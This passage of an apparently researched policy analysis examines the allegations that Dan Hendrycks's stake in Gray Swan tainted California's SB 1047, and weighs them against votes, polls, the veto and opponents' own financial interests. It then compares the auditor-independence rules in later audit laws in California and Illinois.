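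Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in an August 7 letter to Wiener that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill, and that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also wrote that she was "confident of the good intentions" behind it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Later that month Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas. Anna Eshoo, another Democrat, represented part of Silicon Valley. The two warned that the few large AI developers the bill covered might learn to steer their regulators. This came closest to raising a question of self-interest, but they made no complaint about the sponsors.

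Other opponents were just as polite. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, called the bill "well intentioned" in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024). In a letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a group that included the Bay Area Council and NetChoice acknowledged that supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith". Such compliments are a courtesy and prove little about what the writers thought, but someone who wanted to persuade Newsom that the bill was a scheme to sell audits would be unlikely to start by praising its supporters' good faith.

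In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom also called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. He did not mention the sponsors, their donors or the auditors. This omission is weaker evidence than the opponents' letters, because a governor who expects to negotiate with a senator again next year has good reason not to accuse the senator's allies in writing.

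Some press coverage of the fight also left out the charge. On the day the Assembly voted, The American Prospect published a long article by Garrison Lovely that described Hendrycks as having helped craft the bill but did not mention Gray Swan. Lovely favored the bill, so he had little reason to raise the charge.

All three sponsors continued to support the bill, and the campaign gained allies after July, including Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Of the amendments, only the August ban on financial interests for members of the Board of Frontier Models resembles a response to the allegations, but such bans are common, so it may have been unrelated.

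The letters and the veto message cannot rule out that a legislator raised Gray Swan in a hearing, in floor debate or in private, or that a lobbyist spoke to Newsom's staff about it. But the opponents who made their case in writing evidently thought they had better arguments.

### The votes

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists every vote on the bill. Three Senate committees passed it in the spring with no votes against. The table shows the later votes.

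| Date | Body | For and against | Share of votes cast in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate | 32–1 | 97% |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee | 8–0 | 100% |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | 90% |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | 79% |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48–16 | 75% |
| August 29 | Senate | 30–9 | 77% |

Some accounts give slightly different final tallies, but the differences don't affect what follows. The American Prospect reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9, and KQED's updated story, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, gave 41 to 16. Both counts were taken before some members had added their votes. Scott Alexander gave 49 to 15 for the Assembly and 29 to 9 for the Senate on Astral Codex Ten.

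The bill lost ground between July 2 and August 15, and the Pirate Wires article appeared between those dates. Several other things also changed that summer, so the timing doesn't show that the article caused the loss.

The Judiciary Committee and the Appropriations Committee have different members, and neither necessarily resembles the Senate. The fall from 90 percent in the Judiciary Committee to 79 percent in the Appropriations Committee also means very little because both committees are small. If one Judiciary Committee member had switched from yes to no, that committee's figure would have dropped to 80 percent.

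The bill's text also changed in July and August. The August amendments made the bill easier on developers, which should have won it votes, if anything.

Opposition to SB 1047 also grew sharply in August, so an Assembly member who turned against the bill that month had many reasons unrelated to Gray Swan. CalChamber had opposed the bill since the spring, but most of the well-known opponents joined in August. On August 6 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published a commentary against it in Fortune. That week CalChamber (2024) also reported opposition from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses. Eight Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day.

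The Senate allows the fairest comparison because it is the only body that voted both before and after the charge. Seven senators were absent in May, according to LegiScan's page on the bill, while at most one of the 40 did not vote in August. Support fell by only two votes, from 32 to 30, while opposition rose by eight. On net, six of the eight new votes against the bill correspond to senators who had been absent in May. Some of them may have disliked the bill all along, since a California bill needs a majority of all members and not voting has the same effect as voting no.

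The bill received 30 votes in the Senate, where it needed 21, and 48 in the Assembly, where it needed 41. Any votes it lost because of the allegations did not change the result in either house.

The allegations could in theory have affected whether the Legislature overrode the veto, which would have taken two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, where 15 members had not voted. However, the Legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980, and legislators who vote for a bill often won't defy a governor of their own party over it. Any serious damage from the allegations would therefore have come through their influence on Newsom.

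### The polls

Groups on both sides commissioned polls, and the results differed wildly because the pollsters described the bill so differently.

Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely California voters for CalChamber's side on August 9–12. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Before asking for their position, the firm told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". It also told them that some people thought such laws would drive companies and jobs out of California.

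Wiener told The American Prospect that this was the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen. A push poll is meant to change opinions while appearing to measure them. Denise Davis of CalChamber replied that the question came directly from the bill, and pointed to its financial penalties.

CalChamber was partly right. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, so "tens of millions" was possible. The bill still provided for a new state office when the poll took place. But a company that can spend over $100 million on one model is not a small startup in the ordinary sense, and Rosenblatt's respondents could not have known about that threshold.

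The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, got very different results. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians on July 9 and found 59 percent in favor and 20 percent against. The survey included arguments from both sides, including the risk to small and open-source developers. People who already worry about AI might still find its references to cyberattacks and biological weapons more vivid than its references to "red tape".

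The sponsors' own polls were more one-sided. The Action Fund's May poll found 77 percent support. In September, a group affiliated with Economic Security California Action paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey. Its question described tests and safeguards against disasters such as a power grid failure, but gave no argument against the bill. Economic Security California Action reported that 80 percent of respondents wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

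Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, and Dean Ball, who disagreed about the bill, made the best attempt at neutral wording when they wrote the questions together for a survey of 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14. They described the bill's safety protocols, audits and new state board, then opponents' view of its effect on open-source AI and supporters' view of the danger of misuse. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Even among Republicans, 53 percent supported the bill.

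| Poll | Date in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | May | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI | July 9 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Early August | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt | August 9–12 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | 70% | Not reported |
| AIPI with Ball | September 13–14 | 62% | 25% |

Support for the bill rose through the summer in AIPI's first three polls, the opposite of what one would expect if the charge had turned the public against it. Opposition also rose between July and AIPI's poll of early August, because fewer people were undecided. Most respondents had probably never heard of Gray Swan, so the trend is almost no evidence of how they would have reacted to the charge.

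No known poll asked about the sponsors' motives. Of the 15 questions in AIPI's July survey, the closest mentioned that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which is an accusation of dishonesty but doesn't involve money. The survey also asked separately about eight parts of the bill, but not about the audits. None of the five questions that Rosenblatt published was about the sponsors.

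One question in the joint poll included the names of the bill's supporters and opponents. When voters heard the names, support fell to 48 percent, with 33 percent opposed. But AIPI's list of supporters consisted of the Legislature's majority, the Los Angeles Times, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Musk and a large labor union. It did not include CAIS or Hendrycks.

A month before this poll, Ball had published a long article about the sponsors' donors. The poll gave him a chance to put the strongest case against the bill to a thousand voters, but the arguments AIPI reports from it concern open-source AI, concentration of power, present-day harms and federal authority, not the sponsors' funding. Either Ball thought these arguments would be more persuasive, or Colson would not agree to include the funding.

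A better poll would have given all respondents the same neutral description of the bill, and told only half of them that the head of a sponsor's parent charity had owned part of an AI testing company until July. The difference between the two halves' answers would estimate how much the allegation could hurt the bill among people who heard it. It wouldn't show how many people had heard the allegation, or whether it mattered to Newsom.

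### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom had doubts about SB 1047 before anyone had written about Gray Swan. When asked about the bill in May, he avoided a direct answer and said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overregulating, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

Opponents of the bill had already made the arguments in Newsom's veto message. In early April, CalChamber complained that the bill regulated AI technology instead of "its high-risk applications". Newsom objected similarly that it did not consider whether an AI system was "deployed in high-risk environments". Lofgren had written that the bill lacked a sound evidentiary basis, and Newsom wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

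Newsom's central argument, that small models might be as dangerous as large ones, struck many supporters as an excuse. Alexander thought that nobody wanted the bill rejected for being too easy on small models. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a stricter bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. They are probably right. But Newsom didn't invent the argument, since CalChamber had told the Assembly in its August alert that cheaper models could still cause critical harms "unchecked". CalChamber was using this gap to argue that the bill was badly designed, not to ask for stricter rules, and Newsom may have meant the same thing.

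Opponents spent more effort arguing that the bill would harm open-source models and startups. Many small companies build products on models that larger companies release for free. Lofgren argued that developers who could be liable for a stranger's misuse would stop releasing their models, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener's side disputed several of her claims within days, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Newsom did not mention startups or open-source AI in his veto message, but he warned about "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress. Weeks earlier, he had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect".

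Opposition from members of Congress gave Newsom, a Democratic governor, political cover to veto a popular safety bill, since Pelosi had already called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* noted at the time that it was very unusual for members of Congress to intervene in a state bill. But their influence was limited. Rivas voted for the bill nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo urged him to stop it. Newsom also rejected one of their main arguments, that Congress should handle AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". Lofgren repeated the argument for leaving AI to Congress when she praised his veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

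The lobbying is harder to assess because most of it happened in private. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to press Newsom for a veto, according to a Fast Company report that The American Prospect cites. Kinney was close to Newsom, who had broken the state's COVID rules to attend his birthday dinner. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. CalChamber promoted a study by Encina Advisors that predicted large parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave if the bill passed (CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024)).

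Mowshowitz offered three possible explanations for the veto: Newsom feared for innovation, the industry's lobbying worked, or he did what he thought would help him become president. None of them involves Gray Swan, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a supporter of the bill has an obvious reason to blame lobbyists instead of his own side's mistakes. The omission is consistent with the dates and documents, which show that Newsom's doubts, the arguments about risky uses and the campaign by investors all began before July 19. The allegations may have contributed, but every event in the public record can be explained without them.

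### Opponents' own interests

Opponents also had financial interests, some much larger than Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. The same standard should apply to them as to the sponsors. Having a financial interest doesn't prove that someone is biased, and someone who is biased can still be right.

Much of what follows comes from Lovely and Alexander, who both supported the bill. Alexander took most of his account from anonymous supporters of the bill and passed on some rumors about Pelosi that he called conspiratorial. He also describes Lovely as an effective altruist, which critics of the sponsors would consider relevant. The investments and donations are mostly documented, but the explanations of people's motives are guesses by the bill's supporters.

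Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in Meta, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. These interests are real, but nobody could have been misled about their general nature, because people expect a venture capital firm to defend its investments. The criticism is that the firms claimed to speak for "little tech", small companies that lacked lobbyists, and did not stress that they also owned parts of some of the largest AI developers.

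The two firms answered publicly that the bill would hurt small companies. In its open letter, which Goldman quoted, Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and new businesses. The firm may believe this, and it may be true, but the argument does not address the stakes in OpenAI and Meta. The American Prospect includes no reply from either firm about its holdings.

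Fei-Fei Li's position was the most like Hendrycks's. People knew her as a Stanford professor, and Pelosi cited her as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI. She had also founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. According to a passage that Alexander quotes, neither her Fortune commentary nor the members of Congress who relied on it mentioned this. The passage puts the startup's value at over a billion dollars.

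Li's commentary therefore has the same problem as Hendrycks's July 2 testimony. Li and Hendrycks both spoke as independent experts while each owned part of a company the bill might affect, and readers or legislators could not take that into account unless they already knew. It is less clear whether Li stood to gain or lose from the bill. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on World Labs unless it trained a model costing more than $100 million, but the company might have suffered if the bill had led other developers to stop releasing free models. It could also have been awkward to displease an investor that was campaigning against the bill.

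In the commentary, Li called the bill "well-meaning" but argued that its penalties and its limits on open-source development would harm innovation across the country. Alexander doesn't quote a response from her about World Labs or report that she gave up any shares, as Hendrycks had done by then. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice, would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards. A financial interest in an AI company matters more in that role than in a newspaper commentary, because an official adviser owes the public impartial judgment.

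According to Alexander, the billionaire investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. In 2021 Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election and organized other technology leaders against the recall. Alexander thinks Newsom owed Conway favors, but he concedes that Conway had no more AI investments than many other people and that he doesn't understand why Conway cared about the bill. He includes no reply from Conway.

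Any conflict of interest in the veto would be mainly Newsom's, because a donor may ask for a veto but a governor should not grant one to repay a donation. Showing that Newsom did so would require evidence such as a message linking a donation to the veto, or a change of mind just after a meeting with Conway, and Alexander has neither. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen bills regulating AI in the preceding month, so he was not simply doing whatever technology investors wanted, though Alexander considers those bills much less important.

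Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her 2023 disclosure. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three of the eight members of Congress who signed the August 15 letter, had received a total of $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies belonging to groups that opposed the bill. That total includes gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom presumably live in or near the three members' districts, so any politician from Silicon Valley would have similar donors.

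Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they had consulted scientists and engineers on the Science Committee's staff, who regularly talked to universities and companies. This is a possible innocent explanation for why their arguments resembled the industry's, but it doesn't answer the point about donors, which The American Prospect raised nine days later.

The stock market gives a rough idea of how much shareholders like the Pelosis stood to lose. Alexander reports that prediction markets put the chance of the bill becoming law at 33 percent the day before the veto. If investors agreed, share prices already reflected about a third of whatever damage they expected from the law, and the veto should have given that third back:

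rise after the veto ≈ 0.33 × loss expected if the bill became law.

If investors thought the law would cut Nvidia's value by 9 percent, its shares should have risen by about 3 percent. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index, so investors probably did not expect a large loss. An expected loss of 2 percent would have produced a rise of only 0.7 percent, which ordinary daily price changes could easily hide.

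However, if the bill had cut the value of the Pelosis' shares by even 1 percent, they would have lost between $160,000 and $800,000. The calculation also can't be applied to OpenAI or World Labs, whose shares were not publicly traded.

The opponents could be right about open-source AI despite their own interests, just as Hendrycks could be right about catastrophic risk despite his stake in Gray Swan. But the interests on both sides make it hard to treat Gray Swan as a special reason to distrust the sponsors. The largest difference in the sponsors' favor is that Hendrycks gave up his shares before the final votes.

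### What the allegations cost

Hendrycks's shares are the clearest cost, though their value is not public. The loss fell on him personally and not on the campaign.

Responding to the allegations also took time during the weeks when the sponsors were preparing for the August votes. Hendrycks answered critics on X, Calvin disputed the Pirate Wires chronology, and Gray Swan prepared a public statement. Nobody has published an estimate of the hours, but it was probably several days of work for a few people, which would inconvenience a small organization but not cause a bill to fail.

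Goldman was still reporting the charge in November 2024, after the veto. Supporters of the bill also benefited from the affair, because Alexander could cite the divestment when he praised Hendrycks's integrity.

The allegations may have hurt the campaign in other ways, but the evidence for this is indirect. Even if legislators trusted Hendrycks less after July, he continued to advocate for the bill publicly. On August 27 he published an essay in TIME supporting it, in which he wrote that Musk had endorsed the bill days after the two discussed it. An organization that thought its director had become a liability would probably have had Calvin or another sponsor speak for the bill instead.

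The charge may also have made it easier for Newsom's staff to dismiss the sponsors as an interest group no better than the investors on the other side. This is plausible, and Newsom would not have said so in a veto message. But he could have formed the same opinion from the sponsors' funding, which Politico had been covering since 2023, or from listening to people he had known for years.

Prediction market prices from the summer could provide a little evidence. If the odds of the bill becoming law fell sharply just after July 19, with no other news that week, traders evidently thought the charge would hurt its chances, though they might have been wrong about Newsom. The governor's emails and meeting notes from September would be much better evidence, since they could show whether any lobbyist brought up Gray Swan and whether anyone on his staff thought it mattered.

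## Later California audit bills and their rules on auditors' independence

In the two years after Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024, California legislators put audit requirements into at least seven more AI bills, on subjects as different as health care and chatbots. Their continued interest suggests that mandatory audits were not mainly a way to make his shares more valuable. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

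### The audit clause in SB 53

SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047. The version before the Assembly in July 2025 would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model they released, but it set no specific standards for either. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

The Assembly's privacy committee then added a yearly outside audit of whether each large developer was following its own protocol. Its staff had given no reason for the audit mandate in SB 1047, but in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they wrote that this amendment followed a recommendation from the working group Newsom had set up after his veto. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Their draft report stressed "the importance of transparency, third-party auditing", according to a passage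 reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). So outside audits had support from a prominent opponent of SB 1047, who had no known reason to help Gray Swan.

The SB 53 audits would have started in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Under SB 1047 they would have started in 2026. The longer delay would have helped new competitors and reduced any advantage for a company already in business.

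The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, another AI safety group. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, along with the CAIS Action Fund, which did not sponsor SB 53. The reason can't be determined from the list of sponsors alone. The allegations of 2024 may have made Wiener or the fund reluctant to work together again. Or the fund may have preferred to concentrate on its lobbying in Washington, and Calvin, who had done much of its public work on SB 1047, had moved to Encode.

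Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. By then the bill no longer required audits. It created a way to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protected whistleblowers and let the Attorney General seek penalties, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes several other bills that also lost their audit clauses. An earlier version of SB 243, a chatbot bill, required audits, but the version that became law did not. SB 503, a bill on biased AI in health care, also dropped its audits. Neither bill dealt with the catastrophic risks that CAIS works on, which makes it less likely that SB 53 lost its audits because of what people had said about Hendrycks.

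According to the committee's staff, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California by July 2026. They found a possible explanation in a letter from CalChamber and three technology trade groups, who called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and complained that it had no standards or rules of conduct. The staff concluded that legislators were interested in audits but lacked rules on who could do them and how to keep auditors independent. SB 1047 also lacked such rules.

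This explanation covers the bills as a group, not SB 53 in particular. It also relies on what opponents wrote, and businesses that dislike the cost of audits may prefer to argue about professional standards.

### The Illinois mandate

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, which requires yearly independent audits of major AI developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California had not enacted this kind of requirement.

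Shortly before Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as covering developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor had to report on the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. SB 1047's audit clause uses the same phrase. The Illinois auditor also had to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit and explain how the firm managed them.

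The shared phrase suggests that the Illinois drafters borrowed the idea from California, directly or through another bill. They still had to persuade a different legislature to adopt it, two years after Hendrycks gave up his shares. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, publicly supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but the Illinois bill's other duties were closer to those in SB 53, so OpenAI may have changed its mind about the overall burden rather than about audits.

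### The two California laws of 2026

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, and State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813. The laws deal with two kinds of work:

- AB 1405 regulates "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.
- SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models.

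Hendrycks had made a similar distinction in 2024 between auditing compliance and judging the quality of tests. An accounting firm could do much of the work under AB 1405. Gray Swan's skills are closer to the ones SB 813 describes.

Neither law requires developers to undergo audits. The signed text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that its provisions do not require them. In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office called the law a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 sets rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

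The laws could still increase demand for audits. Under SB 813, an audit done to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. A developer worried about lawsuits might buy an audit for that reason alone. Legislators can also require audits later, and Senate staff described AB 1405 as preparation for that.

### Who may audit

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An auditor must pay a yearly fee and give the agency:

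- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any certifications it holds;
- a description of its services in up to 500 words;
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

The agency will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 requires auditors to assign competent people to each audit, but it doesn't make them pass a test before they register. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. It expected the system to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to CalMatters.

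Becoming a verification organization under SB 813 will probably be harder. Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply, but they must show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approval. Approved organizations must report every year on their methods and on any changes in their governance or funding that could affect their independence.

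### Which ties the laws forbid

The rules on auditors' independence changed a great deal while AB 1405 was before the Legislature. The table compares the signed laws with the April 2025 version of AB 1405, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes.

| Tie to the audited company | AB 1405, April 2025 | AB 1405 as signed | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in it | Forbidden, apart from the audit fee | Forbidden if likely to impair independence | The agency considers how the applicant manages conflicts |
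| Auditing work the auditor did for it | No specific rule | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Past employment there | No audit for 12 months | No part in the audit for 12 months, for people who had a material role in what it covers | No specific rule |
| Future employment there | Forbidden for 12 months after the audit | Forbidden to seek or accept a job during the audit | No specific rule |
| Payment for the audit | Allowed | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not if it depends on the result |

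AB 1405 became more lenient about auditors' investments and jobs. An auditor may now take a job with the audited company the day after finishing the audit, as long as the two didn't discuss it earlier. In return, the law now bans auditors from checking their own work, which matters more for a company like Gray Swan.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This gives large accounting firms an advantage, because they already have procedures for avoiding conflicts and a regulator that knows them.

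### The rules applied to Gray Swan

Suppose AB 1405 had been fully in force in July 2024 and Gray Swan had wanted to sell audits as well as tests. Suppose also that a developer had hired Gray Swan to attack a new model, then cited the results as proof of following its own safety protocol. A compliance audit would have had to examine those tests, and Gray Swan couldn't have done it, because it would have been evaluating an assessment it had carried out for the developer.

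The answer is less certain if the audit covers something else, such as how well the developer protects its models from theft. Gray Swan would not be checking its own work, but AB 1405 also forbids an audit when a business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A testing contract worth $2 million a year might well impair a young company's independence, because the company could fear losing the contract if it wrote a critical report. A single $20,000 job three years earlier probably would not. The law sets no dollar limit, though the agency may issue regulations.

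Gray Swan could audit a developer that had never been its customer if it registered and its staff had the right skills. Even then, its founders' other roles could compromise its independence. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, for example, so Gray Swan would hardly be independent of OpenAI. Hendrycks's work for xAI could have raised a similar problem while he was a part-owner of Gray Swan, because the law covers relationships as well as financial interests.

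Under these rules, a company can't both test and audit for the same developer, at least where the audit would cover its tests. SB 1047 had no such rule. But AB 1405 doesn't stop a company from selling tests to a developer that another firm audits, which was always the more likely way for Gray Swan to benefit.

Gray Swan might also have applied to be a verification organization. SB 813 requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess, but it does not specifically ban them from assessing customers who use their other products. The agency's criteria will determine whether Gray Swan could sell a developer software to block attacks and then assess how well the developer's model resisted them.

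The conflict rules in AB 1405 and SB 813 apply to auditors and verifiers, not to people who promote legislation. A co-founder who owned a third of an auditing company could campaign or testify for a bill that forced every developer to buy audits, and the company could still register.

Rules on auditors' independence protect people who rely on an audit and need to know that the auditor has no reason to favor the audited company. An auditor whose founder lobbied for the audit law may meet that standard and do an honest audit. But the founder still has a reason to exaggerate the need for audits when speaking to legislators. Protecting legislators would require a rule for witnesses and sponsors, such as one making them disclose investments in companies that a bill could help. California's 2026 laws contain no such rule, so they would not have stopped Hendrycks from testifying on July 2, 2024,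 or made him disclose his shares.

### Who backed the 2026 laws

AB 1405 had no outside sponsor, and legislative staff list Bauer-Kahan as its source. The sponsor of SB 813 was Fathom, a charity that says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations (Fathom's *Open Letter*). In a statement Fathom published about a federal bill, its co-founder and chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The owner of a verification company would want the same thing, but Fathom, as a charity, has no shareholders to enrich. It can still want influence, and it could in principle apply to become a verification organization, since nonprofits are eligible.

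Opponents raised this possibility in 2025, when SB 813 was a very different bill. It would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defense against most lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity wrote that it was unclear whether any American organization could qualify as a certifier "other than perhaps the sponsor of this legislation". Their letter appears in an April 2025 Senate analysis, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

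This is close to the charge against Hendrycks, although the three groups did not claim in that passage that anyone at Fathom would make money. The part of the charge about power would have applied more to Fathom than to Gray Swan. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, a certifier under the early version of the bill would have written its own plan for judging models, and the Attorney General could not have modified that plan. An applicant would also have audited its own independence from the industry.

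The committee's staff also warned that certifiers would have "an inherent conflict of interest" because they would compete for customers and could attract them by lowering their standards. McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection and to have the Attorney General write conflict rules, including reports on certifiers' boards and donors. The signed law dropped both the certificates and the protection from lawsuits. It also leaves approval to an agency that must consult widely, so Fathom is much less likely to be the only organization that qualifies.

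Some supporters had a more direct financial interest. A-LIGN, which sells cybersecurity and compliance audits, supported AB 1405, and Eticas, which audits algorithms, supported SB 813. Both could gain if the state gives auditors official status and keeps unregistered competitors out. Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills and described its work as "philanthropic and investment efforts". It could therefore own part of a company that would benefit, but the description doesn't show that it does.

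A legislator who sees the auditing companies A-LIGN and Eticas on a list of supporters can easily look up what they sell and discount their opinions. Nobody could do that with Gray Swan, which was still secret when Hendrycks testified.

Anthropic also supported AB 1405, and OpenAI supported both new laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This is weaker evidence than their support for the Illinois mandate, since neither California law requires them to buy an audit. Anthropic had gone further in June 2026 by proposing that developers be required to hire outside evaluators with no financial interest in the developer.

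The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and California's rules might conflict with them. It had also argued that the Legislature was choosing a solution before identifying the problem.

Some supporters openly welcomed a new market for audits. In 2025, TechEquity Action, which had attacked an early version of SB 813, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in support of AB 1405 that the bill would "create a new professional sector of AI auditors" and good jobs in California. In 2024, Pirate Wires had treated the creation of a market as grounds for suspicion.
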